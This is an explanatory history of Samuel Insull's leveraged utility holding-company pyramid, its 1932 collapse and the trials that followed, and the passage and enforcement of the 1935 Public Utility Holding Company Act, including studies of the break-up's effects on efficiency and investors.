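| Company | Income for common stock, normal year | After a 6% fall in revenue | Fall in revenue at which it cannot cover its bond interest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
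| Operating company | $3.80 million | $2.60 million | 25% |
| First holding company | $2.12 million | $0.92 million | 13% |
| Second holding company | $1.45 million | $0.25 million | 8.2% |

The top company's income falls by about 83 per cent. If revenue falls by about 7.2 per cent, the top company can no longer pay its preferred dividends in full, and at 8.2 per cent it cannot pay its bondholders out of income either. The operating company would still earn more than twice its own bond interest.

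If revenue had risen by 6 per cent, the top company's income would have risen by the same 83 per cent, which is why these shares did so well in the 1920s. In a real slump the operating company would burn less coal, so its earnings would fall by fewer dollars than its revenue. But the example is mild in other ways. It assumes that both buyers paid moderate prices, and it has only two holding companies, while the two companies at the top of Insull's group sat above six layers of others. Even so, the three companies have sold $128 million of securities on $100 million of plant, and the extra $28 million is what the holding companies paid above book value.

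Some real pyramids were much steeper than this one. According to the SEC, in 1931 each of five large utility groups was controlled by holders of common stock worth less than 1 per cent of the group's assets. Estimates for Insull vary because share prices changed so much. In one source that Cudahy and Henderson consulted, he controlled at least $500 million of assets with about $27 million, and in another he controlled $3 billion with a fortune of $150 million. In both cases, his money was about 5 per cent of the assets he controlled.

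Insull told the public that his holding companies made investing safer. In a 1925 speech he compared them to insurance because they spread an investor's money over many companies in different towns. This protected investors against the failure of one town's factory or power station, but not against a depression that hit every town at once. The debt in the upper layers made such a depression much more damaging. When a reporter asked him in the late 1920s what would happen if the industry's revenue dropped, he answered that a disastrous slump was "practically inconceivable".

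### Insull's two top companies

Until 1928 Insull had kept control of his companies mostly because the other shareholders were numerous and scattered. Then he learned that Cyrus Eaton, a Cleveland financier, had been buying large blocks of shares through other people. By the middle of the year Eaton owned several times as many shares as Insull. The two men crossed the Atlantic on the same ship that summer and talked often, but neither mentioned the shares. By the end of the trip Insull was convinced that Eaton meant to take over.

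Insull responded by adding another layer, Insull Utility Investments, around the end of 1928. His family and close associates put in their own shares, and the new company sold bonds and non-voting preferred stock to the public to buy more. Its announced purpose was to keep the existing management in place. But existing holders of its common stock had the first right to buy any new common shares, so a rich outsider could build up a stake and threaten Insull again. In September 1929 he formed a second company, Corporation Securities of Chicago, to secure control of the first. Each company held a large minority stake in the other.

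Political Capitalism's *Edison to Enron*, a set of online appendices to a history of the industry, collects several other reasons Insull gave in his speeches. He said investment companies were in fashion, and that at nearly seventy he wanted to leave his affairs in order. In February 1930 a small investor, Maggie Gray, asked him how the two companies differed. "They are about the same," he said. When she asked why he needed both, he replied that they had needed more money.

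Control was expensive because the stock market was booming. Shares in Insull Utility Investments rose from $30 to $147 in the first eight months of 1929, according to American Heritage's *The Fall of Samuel Insull* (2025). The boom also helped Insull refinance much of the structure on better terms, because buyers were eager for new securities. He began paying dividends in shares to save cash for expansion.

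When the market crashed in October, Insull seemed stronger than most. He offered to cover employees who had bought shares with borrowed money and now faced demands from their brokers. This was generous, but it also kept many Insull shares off the market. A few weeks later investors took up all of a $147 million refinancing by Middle West. In late November President Hoover asked business leaders to keep investing as if nothing serious had happened, and Insull committed his companies to $200 million of extra construction. Stock soon became hard to sell, so he paid for the construction mainly by borrowing.

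Insull made his most dangerous commitment in 1930, when Eaton offered to sell his stake. Against the advice of his closest associates, Insull agreed to pay $56 million for all of it. He believed that Continental, a Chicago bank, could finance the purchase, but even Continental and the other Chicago banks together could not. Insull had to borrow $20 million in New York, and he pledged as security the shares in his two top companies on which his control depended.

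A loan of this kind requires more collateral as the share price falls. Suppose a bank lends $20 million against shares worth $30 million and requires the borrower to maintain that ratio. If the price drops by a third, the shares are worth $20 million, and the borrower must pledge half as many shares again. If the price keeps dropping, the borrower eventually has nothing left to pledge. Insull later testified that the purchase had been "a very decided mistake" because he had not arranged long-term financing by selling securities.

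### The failure

The Depression hurt the electric industry much less than most others. Manufacturers' revenue eventually fell by 63 per cent, while the electric industry's fell by only about 6 per cent. By the middle of 1931, however, even this small decline was straining Insull's group. Interest and preferred dividends absorbed any gain in the operating companies' earnings. Companies lower in the group had lent money to the top two to help pay Eaton, and now needed it back for the construction that Insull had promised Hoover.

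In September 1931 Britain stopped exchanging pounds for gold, and American share prices fell by nearly a third in a month. Insull pledged more and more shares to satisfy the banks, and by the end of the year the two top companies had pledged their whole portfolios.

The New York banks brought in a new auditor, Arthur Andersen & Co., which changed how the companies accounted for wear on their plant. Insull had used a retirement reserve, in which a company sets money aside to cover equipment as it goes out of service. Andersen used straight-line depreciation, which spreads the cost of each asset evenly over its expected life and was common among manufacturers. The straight-line charge can be much larger for a growing company whose plant is mostly new. Suppose the operating company in the example above has been setting aside $1.5 million a year, and its $100 million of plant will last thirty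 years. Straight-line depreciation comes to $3.3 million a year, so its annual profit drops by $1.8 million. That would more than wipe out the income of the top holding company, even though the operating company has the same customers and the same cash.

Under Andersen's depreciation method, Middle West was insolvent, and applying the method to earlier years implied that the company had never made a profit. McDonald regarded this as a bookkeeping trick that gave the bankers an excuse to do as they liked, and accountants who testified at Insull's later trial defended Insull's method. But federal investigators also listed inadequate depreciation among the holding companies' unsound practices, so Andersen's doubts were not limited to the bankers' side. Both methods were respectable, but Middle West's profits were so thin that they disappeared when an auditor switched from Insull's method to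 Andersen's.

In April 1932 the banks refused to renew a $10 million loan to Middle West, and the company went into receivership. Insull tried to raise money by selling his estate and handing over his life insurance, but this did not help. On 6 June he resigned from all his posts, including 85 directorships and 11 company presidencies.

Samuel Insull's three large operating companies in the Chicago area did not fail. Time's *Shaken Empire (Cont'd)*, written during the collapse, reported that their earnings were nearly as good as ever and that two of them, Commonwealth Edison and Peoples Gas, still had money in the bank and good credit.

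### Who lost money

Early estimates put investors' losses in the Insull companies at close to $800 million. *Losses to the Public in the Insull Collapse* (Taylor, 1962) gives the most careful count, following the securities until the last reorganisation was complete in 1946. Cudahy and Henderson report its finding that the public held $2.647 billion of Insull securities in 1932 and eventually lost $638 million, or 24.1 per cent. Nearly all the losses were in the holding companies and investment trusts above the operating companies.

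Investors as a group recovered about three-quarters of their money, much more than the usual story of total ruin suggests. But investors in the operating companies lost little, so the losses fell heavily on people who had bought into the upper layers. A government lawyer who watched investors file their claims in Chicago described clerks, schoolteachers, shopkeepers and farmers holding worthless papers. Many of them had bought because they trusted a local electric company they had used for years.

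Other groups suffered as well. According to the SEC, 53 holding companies with about $1.6 billion of publicly held securities went bankrupt between 1929 and 1936. Another 23 defaulted on interest and asked their investors to accept new terms. Among the utilities at the bottom of the pyramids, 36 with $345 million of publicly held securities went into bankruptcy or receivership, and 16 more defaulted on interest. The SEC's staff attributed the utilities' trouble partly to excessive fees, dividends and loans to their parent companies. Holding companies could therefore harm the utilities they controlled, although Insull's main operating companies escaped such harm.

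### The case against the bankers

McDonald's 1962 biography gives a different explanation. In his account, bankers at J.P. Morgan's firm wanted to bring the whole industry under one holding company, the United Corporation, and Insull was in the way. After he pledged his shares in New York, they pushed down the price to get more of them. Then they used the new auditor to destroy his reputation, so that they would look like rescuers when they took over. Finally, they persuaded his companies' outside directors that lenders would not renew $60 million of loans unless he left.

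This explanation has some support. Insull had deliberately given his business to Chicago firms, so New York bankers had earned nothing from it, and he later thought that better relations with them might have saved him. Cudahy and Henderson also accept much of McDonald's story, but they rely so heavily on his book that their agreement adds little independent evidence.

Most reviewers did not believe in a conspiracy against Insull, and Political Capitalism quotes several of them. Otis Pease thought it reasonable for Wall Street to refuse him more credit after his judgement had failed. Ralph Hidy saw an ordinary struggle for business between Chicago and New York bankers. The business historian Alfred Chandler wrote that the Depression and the structure of the holding companies deserved more of the blame, and that bankers had more pressing concerns in the spring of 1932 than breaking Insull.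 The appendices leave the question open because the reviewers had seen much less of the evidence than McDonald had.

The reviewers' explanation is more convincing. The bankers could seize control only because Insull had borrowed against his controlling shares, and they did not cause Britain to leave the gold standard. A plot against one man is also unlikely to be the main cause when 53 holding companies failed. The bankers' hostility may well explain why help did not come in April 1932 and why Insull personally lost everything. Insull later blamed his own optimism, saying he had overestimated the country's ability to recover and had kept spending in 1931 because he thought the worst was over.

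### The trials

Insull left for Europe after he resigned. By then he was a national villain, and grand juries charged him with embezzlement, mail fraud and hiding assets from creditors. He settled in Greece, whose courts refused to extradite him. When the Greek government told him to leave, he boarded a steamship, and Turkish officials handed him over when it reached Istanbul in the spring of 1934.

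Insull's first trial, with sixteen other defendants, opened in Chicago that October. The government built its case from Insull's own records, with more than 2,500 exhibits. Insull told the jury how he had risen from office boy to head of an empire. The jurors took about five minutes to agree to acquit everyone, then waited two hours to avoid suspicion of bribery. One of them, a former sheriff, said he had never heard of crooks who wrote down their whole scheme and kept honest records of it. In 1935 a state jury acquitted Insull of embezzling $66,000 from Middle West, and in a third trial the judge ended the case in his favour as soon as the prosecution had finished.

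The judge in the first trial, James Wilkerson, may have helped the defence. Political Capitalism points out that he had once chaired the Illinois utilities commission, that a prominent adviser to President Roosevelt had blocked his promotion, and that his four most important rulings all favoured the defence. This is a reason to treat the first verdict with caution, but it does not explain why a state jury reached the same verdict.

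The acquittals are good evidence that Insull had not set out to cheat anyone, but they do not show that his companies were sound. He had put much of his own fortune into them and lost it. Most of what brought the group down, including the layers of debt and the loans against shares, was legal, and until 1933 no federal law set out what a company had to disclose when it sold securities to the public.

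Howard Hopson, who ran the rival Associated Gas & Electric, had once headed the division of New York's utility commission that dealt with companies' capital. His tangled group of more than 250 companies went bankrupt in 1940. Hopson received a five-year prison sentence for mail fraud, partly because he had sold management services to his own companies at unreasonable prices.

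## How did the collapse become federal law?

Congress passed the main federal laws on electric power between 1933 and 1936, after Insull's companies failed, but reformers had started work well before that. The Senate ordered the investigation behind the most important law in February 1928, twenty months before the stock market crashed. The failures of 1932 then made some kind of federal regulation very hard to stop. Congress still disagreed about how strict it should be, and in June 1935 the Senate kept the plan to break up the holding companies by only one vote.

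### A regulator's campaign money

In 1926 Frank Smith, who chaired the Illinois commission that regulated Insull's companies, challenged U.S. Senator William McKinley in the Republican primary. Cudahy and Henderson report that Insull gave Smith's campaign manager $125,000 in cash and spent nearly $34,000 more on publicity against the World Court, Smith's main campaign issue. Insull also gave $15,000 to the leading Democrat, about 80 per cent of that candidate's funds, and $10,000 to a group that backed McKinley, though he denied having known whom it supported. In all, he contributed more than $238,000 to the race.

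McDonald, Insull's biographer, attributed the gifts to an old feud with McKinley, who owned streetcar lines. Smith's record as a regulator partly supports this, since he had not especially favored Insull. But a regulated company had paid for its regulator's campaign, and a Senate committee on election spending made the payments public. Smith won the general election, but the Senate refused to seat him.

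Senators who wanted the federal government to develop electric power saw the dispute over Smith's seat as an opportunity. George Norris, a Nebraska Republican, argued that keeping Smith out would not cost Illinois a vote, since it was "a question of Mr. Insull being deprived of his votes". Norris and his allies said a "power trust" was corrupting elections. In 1928 the Senate told the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the agency that polices unfair business practices, to investigate the country's gas and electric companies.

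The inquiry took seven years and produced 84 volumes of findings and exhibits by Cudahy and Henderson's count, or 96 by Huitt's in *Natural Gas Regulation Under the Holding Company Act*. The reports covered the abuses within each group and trading in the holding companies' own shares. Wiley Rutledge, a law school dean who later joined the Supreme Court, gave an example of this trading in *The Future of the Interstate Power Holding Company* (1935). Between April 1927 and December 1930, one system sold about $1.15 billion of its common stock and bought back $957 million. The trading pushed up the price before the crash and supported it afterwards, but brought in only about $81 million of new capital.

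The FTC listed nineteen "questionable practices" and concluded that many of them could be described only with words such as "fraud, deceit, misrepresentation, dishonesty, breach of trust, and oppression". Its financial recommendations reached the Senate in January 1935, nine days before the holding-company bill did.

### Publicity and customer ownership

The FTC also investigated how the industry had influenced public opinion. In the 1920s the National Electric Light Association ran a nationwide campaign against city-owned power. Companies spent heavily on newspaper advertising and sent editors ready-made articles, which many printed without naming the source. According to HistoryNet, the industry also circulated school lesson plans that praised the utilities and justified higher rates.

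Rutledge thought the sale of stock to customers served the same purpose, because it weakened the demand for lower rates. The arithmetic supports him. Martin Insull put the average household's electric bill at 8½ cents a day, or about $31 a year. A family with $500 of preferred stock paying 6 per cent received $30 a year in dividends, while a 10 per cent rate cut would save it $3. It might well worry more about keeping the dividend than about lowering its rates.

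This protection ended when the dividends stopped. The Insull failure hit about 600,000 shareholders and 500,000 bondholders, and Cudahy and Henderson conclude that Insull lost his most devoted supporters almost overnight as a result. The industry's leaders tried to distance themselves from him. In 1933 they dissolved the National Electric Light Association and replaced it with the Edison Electric Institute, which according to Phenomenal World's *Governing the Grid* (2026) was meant to improve public relations and influence the coming legislation.

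But not every investor supported reform after the losses. Many people still owned shares in surviving holding companies and had reason to fear that a break-up would cost them what they had left. The industry relied on those fears in 1935.

### Roosevelt's programme

As governor of New York, Franklin Roosevelt had fought the power companies and set up a state power authority in 1931. In September 1932, five months after Middle West Utilities failed, he made the subject part of his presidential campaign. *Campaign Address in Portland, Oregon on Public Utilities* (1932) set out an eight-point plan under which power companies would have to publish their dealings and the Federal Power Commission would regulate the holding companies.

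Roosevelt also wanted regulators to base electricity prices on "prudent investment", the money a company had sensibly spent on its plant. Many regulators instead used an estimate of what the plant would cost to replace, which left room for argument and inflated values. Under Roosevelt's proposal, if a company sold a $100 million plant to an affiliate for $120 million, the affiliate would still earn a return on only $100 million. He said that, with some exceptions, developing utilities should remain "a function for private initiative and private capital".

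The first new laws covered the sale of securities in every industry. In February 1933 a Senate committee investigating Wall Street, with Ferdinand Pecora as its chief lawyer, spent its first three days of testimony on Insull. Charles Dawes, a former U.S. vice president, admitted that his Chicago bank had lent Insull's companies more than state law allowed. That May the House debated the Securities Act for five hours and passed it without a dissenting vote.

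The Act required companies that sold new securities to the public to disclose the important risks fully and accurately, and exposed them to lawsuits and criminal penalties if they did not. The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 extended federal rules to trading on the stock exchanges and created the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to enforce both laws. The federal rules closed a gap in state securities laws, which usually exempted a utility's securities if a commission regulated its operating company.

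The disclosure rules prohibited little, however. A promoter could still build a pyramid if the documents described it honestly. Cudahy and Henderson doubt that fuller disclosure would have saved Insull's investors, because his companies' structure was already so hard to follow that a careful buyer would have been suspicious. People had bought the shares because they trusted Insull.

### Public competition

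Roosevelt also put the government in the power business. At Portland he said that federal power projects would serve as a "yardstick" that let people compare a private company's prices with those of a public supplier. Norris had spent years trying to get the government to run a wartime power project at Muscle Shoals, Alabama. In 1933 Congress created the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federal corporation that took over Muscle Shoals, built dams along the Tennessee River and sold the power, giving preference to towns and cooperatives.

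Roosevelt set up the Rural Electrification Administration in 1935 to lend money for bringing power to the countryside, and Congress made it permanent in 1936. Much of the money went to cooperatives, which are companies owned by their customers. Private companies had mostly left farms without power because each mile of line served so few of them. According to Phenomenal World, the federal programmes electrified rural America in roughly fifteen years.

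Low prices from public power suppliers gave customers and regulators grounds to question high private ones, and a town with access to cheap public power could credibly threaten to replace its private supplier. But public prices were an inexact yardstick, because public suppliers, like the city plants before them, borrowed more cheaply and usually paid less tax.

Neither programme needed the Insull crash as a justification. Norris had made the case for Muscle Shoals when utility shares were booming, and the farms had no electricity whether holding companies prospered or failed. But after the crash, the industry had much less influence with which to resist either programme.

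### The holding-company bill

In July 1934 Roosevelt set up a National Power Policy Committee to coordinate federal policy. He wanted electricity to be cheaper and more widely available, as he explained in his *Letter to Secretary of the Interior Harold L. Ickes* (1934). After the Democrats gained seats in that autumn's elections, he asked his staff for a bill on holding companies. Benjamin Cohen and Thomas Corcoran, two government lawyers, drafted it, and Senator Burton Wheeler of Montana and Representative Sam Rayburn of Texas introduced it in February 1935.

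The following month Roosevelt sent Congress the committee's report with his *Message to Congress Recommending Regulation of Public Utility Holding Companies*. He argued for abolishing most holding companies because electricity was a local business, and he wanted its control and profits returned "to the localities which produce the business and create the wealth". He also thought the abuses were inherent in the holding company itself.

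Section 11 of the bill as introduced, which opponents called the "death sentence", would have dissolved nearly all interstate power holding companies by 1940. A group could keep a geographically and economically integrated system if it could prove a special need for it. On 1 July 1935, the bill's title still gave its purpose as the "control and elimination" of public-utility holding companies, according to the Congressional Record (1935).

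Rutledge supported the principle mainly because of the abuses. He argued that no regulator could follow costs through dozens of related companies, and that enough regulation to stop every abuse would be more bureaucratic than breaking up the groups. But he thought the five-year deadline might be too short, and suggested dropping it and letting the regulator decide each case.

Joseph Kennedy, the SEC's first chairman, objected to giving the agency this power. According to the SEC Historical Society's *431 Days*, he warned Roosevelt and Wheeler that it would expose the young agency to pressures it might not withstand. He submitted a draft of his resignation at almost the same time as Roosevelt signed the law.

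### The industry's case

The industry's leaders admitted there had been abuses but wanted Congress to correct them without dismantling the companies. Their most effective argument was that dismantling them would hurt investors. A utility official told the House committee that distributing a holding company's shares among its own stockholders was too complicated, and that raising cash instead "would entail loss of most of the value of the company's assets".

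Rutledge replied that, if this was true, the securities had little real value apart from control over the operating companies, so the losses had already happened and the bill would only reveal them. That is a good answer for a group whose books were full of inflated values, but a weaker one for a sound group, because forcing many owners to sell in the same few years, during a depression, could push down the price of even good power companies. Rutledge partly conceded this by suggesting a flexible deadline.

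The companies also said that holding companies had expanded the power supply, cut costs and lowered prices since 1910, and they repeated Insull's claim that distant holdings spread investors' risk. Rutledge accepted that service had grown and prices had fallen, but he attributed much of this to better engineering. He thought city-owned and independent companies had done about as well and probably charged no more. He also saw no operating reason to connect plants in Colorado with others in Missouri, Illinois and Maine.

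This was probably the industry's weakest point. Its leaders could show that companies gained from belonging to a regional network, but the bill already made an exception for integrated systems. To defend the national groups, they had to rely on the argument for diversification, which the bankruptcies of the Depression had badly damaged.

### The lobbying war and the votes

Cudahy and Henderson call the bill the most bitterly contested of the New Deal, Roosevelt's programme of reforms. The companies spent millions of dollars on letters, pamphlets and advertisements, and claimed in some of their publicity that Roosevelt supported the bill because he had suffered a mental breakdown. The administration lobbied too. According to Time's *Rear Row Voice*, Corcoran and Cohen advised senators privately in the cloakrooms during ten days of debate, and several representatives complained of pressure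 from officials.

The House voted on section 11 several times, and later accounts sometimes confuse the votes. The table lists the main 1935 votes in order.

| Date | Question | For | Against |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 11 June | Senate: remove the "death sentence" | 44 | 45 |
| 11 June | Senate: require a finding of guilt against each company first | 43 | 45 |
| 11 June | Senate: pass the bill | 56 | 32 |
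| 1 July | House: adopt the "death sentence" | 146 | 216 |
| 2 July | House: replace the Senate's bill with the House committee's milder one | 258 | 147 |
| 2 July | House: delete section 11 altogether | 93 | 312 |
| 2 July | House: pass the bill | 323 | 81 |
| 1 August | House: accept the Senate's section 11 | 155 | 209 |
| 22 August | House: accept a compromise | 219 | 142 |
| 24 August | House: approve the final bill | 222 | 112 |

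The closest vote was on Senator William Dieterich's amendment to remove the "death sentence", which the roll-call database Voteview lists as *74th Congress > Senate > Vote 71*. If one senator had switched sides, the Senate would have removed the clause. The next amendment, which Voteview attributes to Augustine Lonergan of Connecticut, would have required the regulator to prove wrongdoing by each company before forcing it to sell anything. The law would then have worked much like ordinary antitrust enforcement, which depended on long lawsuits against one firm at a time.

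The House vote of 1 July was a teller vote, in which officials count members without recording their names. But reporters from the Scripps-Howard newspapers asked members how they had voted and published a list, which Senator Hugo Black of Alabama had printed in the Congressional Record. The reporters identified 152 votes for the clause and 225 against, slightly more on each side than the official count, so a few of the names must be wrong. By their count, Roosevelt's fellow Democrats voted 135 to 132 for the clause, and Republicans voted 93 to 7 against it.

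Members reacted differently to the same disaster. Virgil Chapman, a Kentucky Democrat, told the House in 1933 that a securities law would have saved thousands who "shudder at the mention of Insull's name". In the same debate, Kent Keller, an Illinois Democrat, asked who could be sure there would not be another Insull. The reporters' list for 1935 has Keller voting for the "death sentence" and Chapman against it. Both wanted investors to have better information, but only Keller was willing to break up the companies.

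The House passed a holding-company bill by four to one on 2 July. Cudahy and Henderson write that the Act seemed on the brink of defeat that summer, but this was true only of the Senate's version of section 11. Opposition to the Senate's text was also weaker than that day's vote to replace it suggests. Thomas Blanton of Texas, who had supported the "death sentence" the day before, urged members to vote for the House version because he expected negotiators from the two chambers to improve it. Rayburn, the bill's sponsor, also voted for the House version.

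Also on 2 July, Black asked the Senate to investigate the lobbying. His committee seized company correspondence and discovered that a utility executive had arranged for Western Union to send about a thousand telegrams to a congressman in the names of residents of a small Pennsylvania town. Other senders had copied names from telephone directories. The fake telegrams make it impossible to know how many small investors opposed the bill, though some certainly did.

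This scandal may have helped to pass the bill, but the change to section 11 probably mattered more. Cudahy and Henderson suggest that the scandal soon gave Roosevelt the votes he needed, but the House rejected the Senate's version of section 11 on 1 August, after newspapers had begun reporting the false signatures by 28 July. The vote was 209 to 155, only a little closer than the one a month before. Black's hearings continued, and three weeks later the House accepted a compromise by a margin of 77 votes.

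### What the 1935 Act required

Roosevelt signed the Public Utility Act on 26 August 1935. Its first part was the Public Utility Holding Company Act, and section 1 of that law gave Congress's reasons, based on the FTC's findings. Investors could not get the information they needed, and companies had issued securities on the basis of fictitious values. Local utilities had paid excessive charges in deals that suffered from "an absence of arm's-length bargaining" because the same people controlled both sides. The holding companies that owned these utilities had obstructed state regulation. Congress also found harm where the growth of holding companies "bears no relation to economy of management and operation".

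The rest of the law addressed these findings fairly directly. Unless the SEC exempted them, holding companies had to register with it and get its approval before issuing securities or buying utilities. The SEC could also set their accounting rules and control dividends. The Act banned holding companies from borrowing from their own utilities and required companies within a group to provide services to those utilities at cost. The parent in the earlier example, which spent $1 million on engineering, could no longer charge its utility $3 million for it.

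The second part of the Public Utility Act, now called the Federal Power Act, filled the gap left by the *Attleboro* ruling by giving the Federal Power Commission authority over interstate transmission and over wholesale sales of electricity across state lines, such as Narragansett's to Attleboro. The states kept control of the prices that households paid. The original bill would also have made power lines "common carriers", which must carry other companies' electricity for a fee. Congress dropped that requirement, so a town surrounded by one company's lines could still have trouble buying power from anyone else.

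Section 11 required the SEC to limit each holding company to a single integrated system, meaning power plants and lines in one area that could work together, plus any closely related businesses. The SEC also had to simplify the companies' finances and distribute voting rights fairly among investors. Huitt considers the law unique in American regulation because it required an agency to break up existing businesses and rebuild two industries on a pattern that Congress had chosen. The law was meant to make the holding companies small enough for state commissions to regulate.

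The compromise softened this in three ways:

- **The deadline.** The 1940 date disappeared. According to Voteview, the House agreed that the SEC should act "as soon as practicable" after 1 January 1938, which was close to what Rutledge had proposed.
- **Additional systems.** A group could keep a second or third integrated system if it met three conditions. The system would lose substantial economies by becoming independent, it lay in the same state or an adjoining one, and the combined group was not too large for local management, efficient operation or effective regulation.
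- **Layers.** The Senate's bill had allowed only one layer of holding companies above the operating companies. The final law allowed two.

Suppose a group's main system is in Illinois and it owns others in Indiana, Texas and Maine. It could ask to keep the Indiana system, because Indiana borders Illinois, but it would have to show that separating it would waste a lot of money. It would have to sell the Texas and Maine systems however well they were run. The two-layer pyramid in the earlier example would just fit within the limit on layers, but Insull's much taller one would not.

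In his *Letter on the Public Utility Holding Company Bill* (1935), Roosevelt told Rayburn that the compromise was "a greater recession from the Senate bill" than he wanted. He urged the House to accept it anyway, because many members wanted a law before the session ended. The industry had won more time and some exceptions, but the national groups still had to break up.

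## Did the 1935 reforms work?

The 1935 Act broke up the national holding companies, as its supporters had intended, although this took until about 1952. Its effects on investors and customers are harder to judge. Share prices fell when the law looked more likely to pass, but companies became more efficient after they left the holding groups. It is unclear how much of that gain reached customers. The regulatory system began to weaken in the 1970s, and Congress repealed the holding-company law in 2005.

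### The refusal to register

After 1 December 1935, the Act barred a holding company from using the mails or interstate commerce for most of its business unless it registered with the SEC. Much of the industry refused. Time reported in 1937 that companies worth more than $11 billion had held out for fourteen months. By the middle of 1936, the SEC also faced 58 lawsuits against the Act.

The government wanted to choose which case the Supreme Court heard first, because the Court had recently struck down several New Deal laws. In November 1935 the SEC sued Electric Bond and Share, whose subsidiaries sold power or gas in 32 states. The SEC Historical Society's *William O. Douglas and the Growing Power of the SEC* calls it the biggest holding company and says the agency's lawyers built the case with the earlier defeats in mind. The suit sought only to make the company register, which meant filing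 details of its structure, finances and contracts, and left the "death sentence" out of the argument.

The company wanted a ruling on the whole Act. Its lawyers argued that courts could not judge the registration requirement separately because it served only to bring companies under a system of unconstitutional controls. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected this argument six to one in *Electric Bond & Share Co. v. Securities and Exchange Comm'n* (1938). Chief Justice Charles Evans Hughes pointed to a clause providing that if one part of the Act fell, the rest would stand. He reasoned that requiring companies to supply information was useful by itself, because Congress needs to know what they are doing before it can decide how to regulate them. He left the other provisions open to challenge.

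Some companies had already given in and registered. A lower court had ruled in January 1937 that a utility could register without conceding that the rest of the Act was constitutional, and registered companies could sell new securities while interest rates were low. After the Supreme Court's decision, the others registered too.

### One system for each company

The SEC then invited the groups to propose plans for complying with section 11. *Organizational Form and Firm Performance* (Pérez-González 2015) recounts that the first plans mostly tried to justify keeping the scattered properties. In 1940 the agency began formal proceedings against the largest groups.

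One of them was the North American Company, which controlled about eighty companies in seventeen states and the District of Columbia. They served more than three million electricity customers and ran railways, a coal mine and amusement parks. The SEC ordered North American to keep one integrated system and give up the rest. The company replied that it was only a large investor that left decisions to local managers, and that Congress had no power over it because owning shares is not commerce.

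In *North American Co. v. SEC* (1946), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the order by six to nothing. Justice Frank Murphy accepted that owning shares, in the abstract, might not be commerce. But the shares gave North American its power over the subsidiaries, and a constant flow of securities, instructions and money across state lines depended on those shares. The company's managers had interfered little because they had often chosen the local managers themselves. Murphy also ruled that the SEC did not have to prove North American had committed any of the abuses listed in the Act, since Congress may legislate to prevent harm. The Senate had come within two votes of requiring such proof in 1935.

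North American also argued that the order took its property without compensation. Murphy answered that the Act did not force anyone to dump shares on the market. A holding company could instead give its subsidiaries' shares to its own shareholders, and both the SEC and a court had to find the plan fair. An investor who owned 1 per cent of a holding company with three utilities and no debts would own 1 per cent of each utility after the break-up. This was a better answer than any given in 1935 to the industry's warning that a break-up would destroy most of the companies' value.

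The ruling came three years after the Court had agreed to hear the appeal, partly because so many justices had worked on the Act. Stanley Reed and Robert Jackson had defended it for the government and William O. Douglas had chaired the SEC, so all three stood aside. Chief Justice Stone had also withdrawn, but returned to give the Court a quorum. The majority included Hugo Black, who had led the Senate's lobbying investigation, and Wiley Rutledge, who had argued for the Act as a law school dean. In November 1946 the Court also upheld the other half of section 11, which required simpler corporate structures.

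According to Time, the result surprised nobody by 1946, because most holding companies had already begun to break up. By mid-1944 they had shed 266 companies with more than $3.75 billion in assets. Typically the top company disappeared, its largest regional system survived as a separate business, and investors received or bought the rest. The delay probably helped those investors, because many of the sales took place in a growing economy rather than the depressed one of 1935.

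The break-up changed the industry thoroughly. Between 1929 and 1932, according to the SEC, three groups had generated 44.5 per cent of the electricity that private companies produced. Pérez-González traced who owned the main operating companies before and after the break-up:

| Holding companies stacked above the operating company | 1935 | 1955 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None (independent) | 14% | 59% |
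| One | 21% | 39% |
| Two | 28% | 2% |
| More than two | 36% | 0% |

In 1935 Congress also began to tax the dividends that one company pays to another, which made every extra layer of a pyramid more expensive. Some economists attribute the end of American pyramids to this tax. Bank and Cheffins tested this explanation with reports that owners of 10 per cent or more of a listed company's shares filed with the SEC between 1936 and 1938. If the tax had been decisive, companies should have sold their large holdings in other companies. Few did, and many bought more. The tax was small because most of each dividend remained exempt. Three years may have been too short for the tax to take effect. But a tax would have pushed compact and scattered groups alike to break up, and the scattered groups broke up far more often, as section 11 required.

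### Did independence make the companies better?

Pérez-González found that in 1937 and 1939, before the break-up, companies in holding groups produced 25 per cent more output from the same inputs than independent companies, lost 16 per cent less energy and charged 23 per cent less. Most of these advantages disappeared in companies with four or more layers of holding companies above them. Even for the simpler groups, the comparison is weak evidence that parents improved their companies, because parents may have bought companies that were already performing well.

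Pérez-González used geography to get around this problem. The Act let a compact group keep most of its companies but forced a scattered group to give up many, so whether a company became independent depended partly on where its sister companies were, not only on how well it was run. He measured how scattered each group was by the share of its companies at least 500 miles from the top company. Companies in the most scattered third of the sample were 2.9 times as likely to be independent by 1955 as those in the least scattered third.

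He then compared the performance of 179 companies in 1937–39 with their performance in 1955–60. He used a method called instrumental variables, which works roughly like this. Suppose that 30 per cent of companies from compact groups and 80 per cent of those from scattered groups became independent, and that the yearly return on assets rose by 2 percentage points more among companies from scattered groups. If being in a scattered group affected returns only by making independence more likely, then the 50-point difference in independence caused the 2-point difference in returns. Independence would therefore raise a company's return by 4 percentage points (2 ÷ 0.5).

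His actual estimate was a rise of 3 to 4.2 points, which is large relative to the average return of 9.3 per cent. Independent companies also produced 25 to 35 per cent more, although the estimates are imprecise and the true gain could be below 10 per cent. The share of energy they lost fell by 2.2 points, or about a fifth. Their overhead costs did not rise noticeably, which counts against the holding companies' claim that small utilities needed their shared experts.

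The productivity gains came from companies that were already efficient before the break-up. Among the less efficient ones, Pérez-González could not distinguish the change in productivity from zero, although their profits rose too. He suggests that large groups had held back their best companies by treating all of them alike.

The method fails if distance mattered for some other reason. Many parents had their headquarters in the Northeast, so a company 500 miles away was probably more likely to be in the South or West, where the population grew quickly after the war. Fast growth could have raised returns under any owner. When Pérez-González accounted for differences between companies, such as size, the gain in output shrank but the gain in productivity remained. Independence probably helped, but how much is uncertain.

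Holding companies kept one clear advantage, which was that they could avoid some tax. A group could place more of its debt in high-tax states, where interest payments saved more tax, and less in others. When companies in states that taxed corporate income became independent, they cut their debt and so gave up some of these savings.

### Why investors could lose while customers gained

Investors in 1935 expected the Act to hurt them. In *The Public Utility Pyramids*, Mahoney (2012) found that around the main legislative events, shares in both parent companies and their subsidiaries fell when the Act looked more likely to pass and rose when it looked less likely. The subsidiaries also had outside shareholders. If parents had been draining money from subsidiaries, the subsidiaries' shares should have risen when the Act looked more likely to pass, while the parents' shares fell. Mahoney takes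 the results as support for the view that outside shareholders had benefited from having a parent in control.

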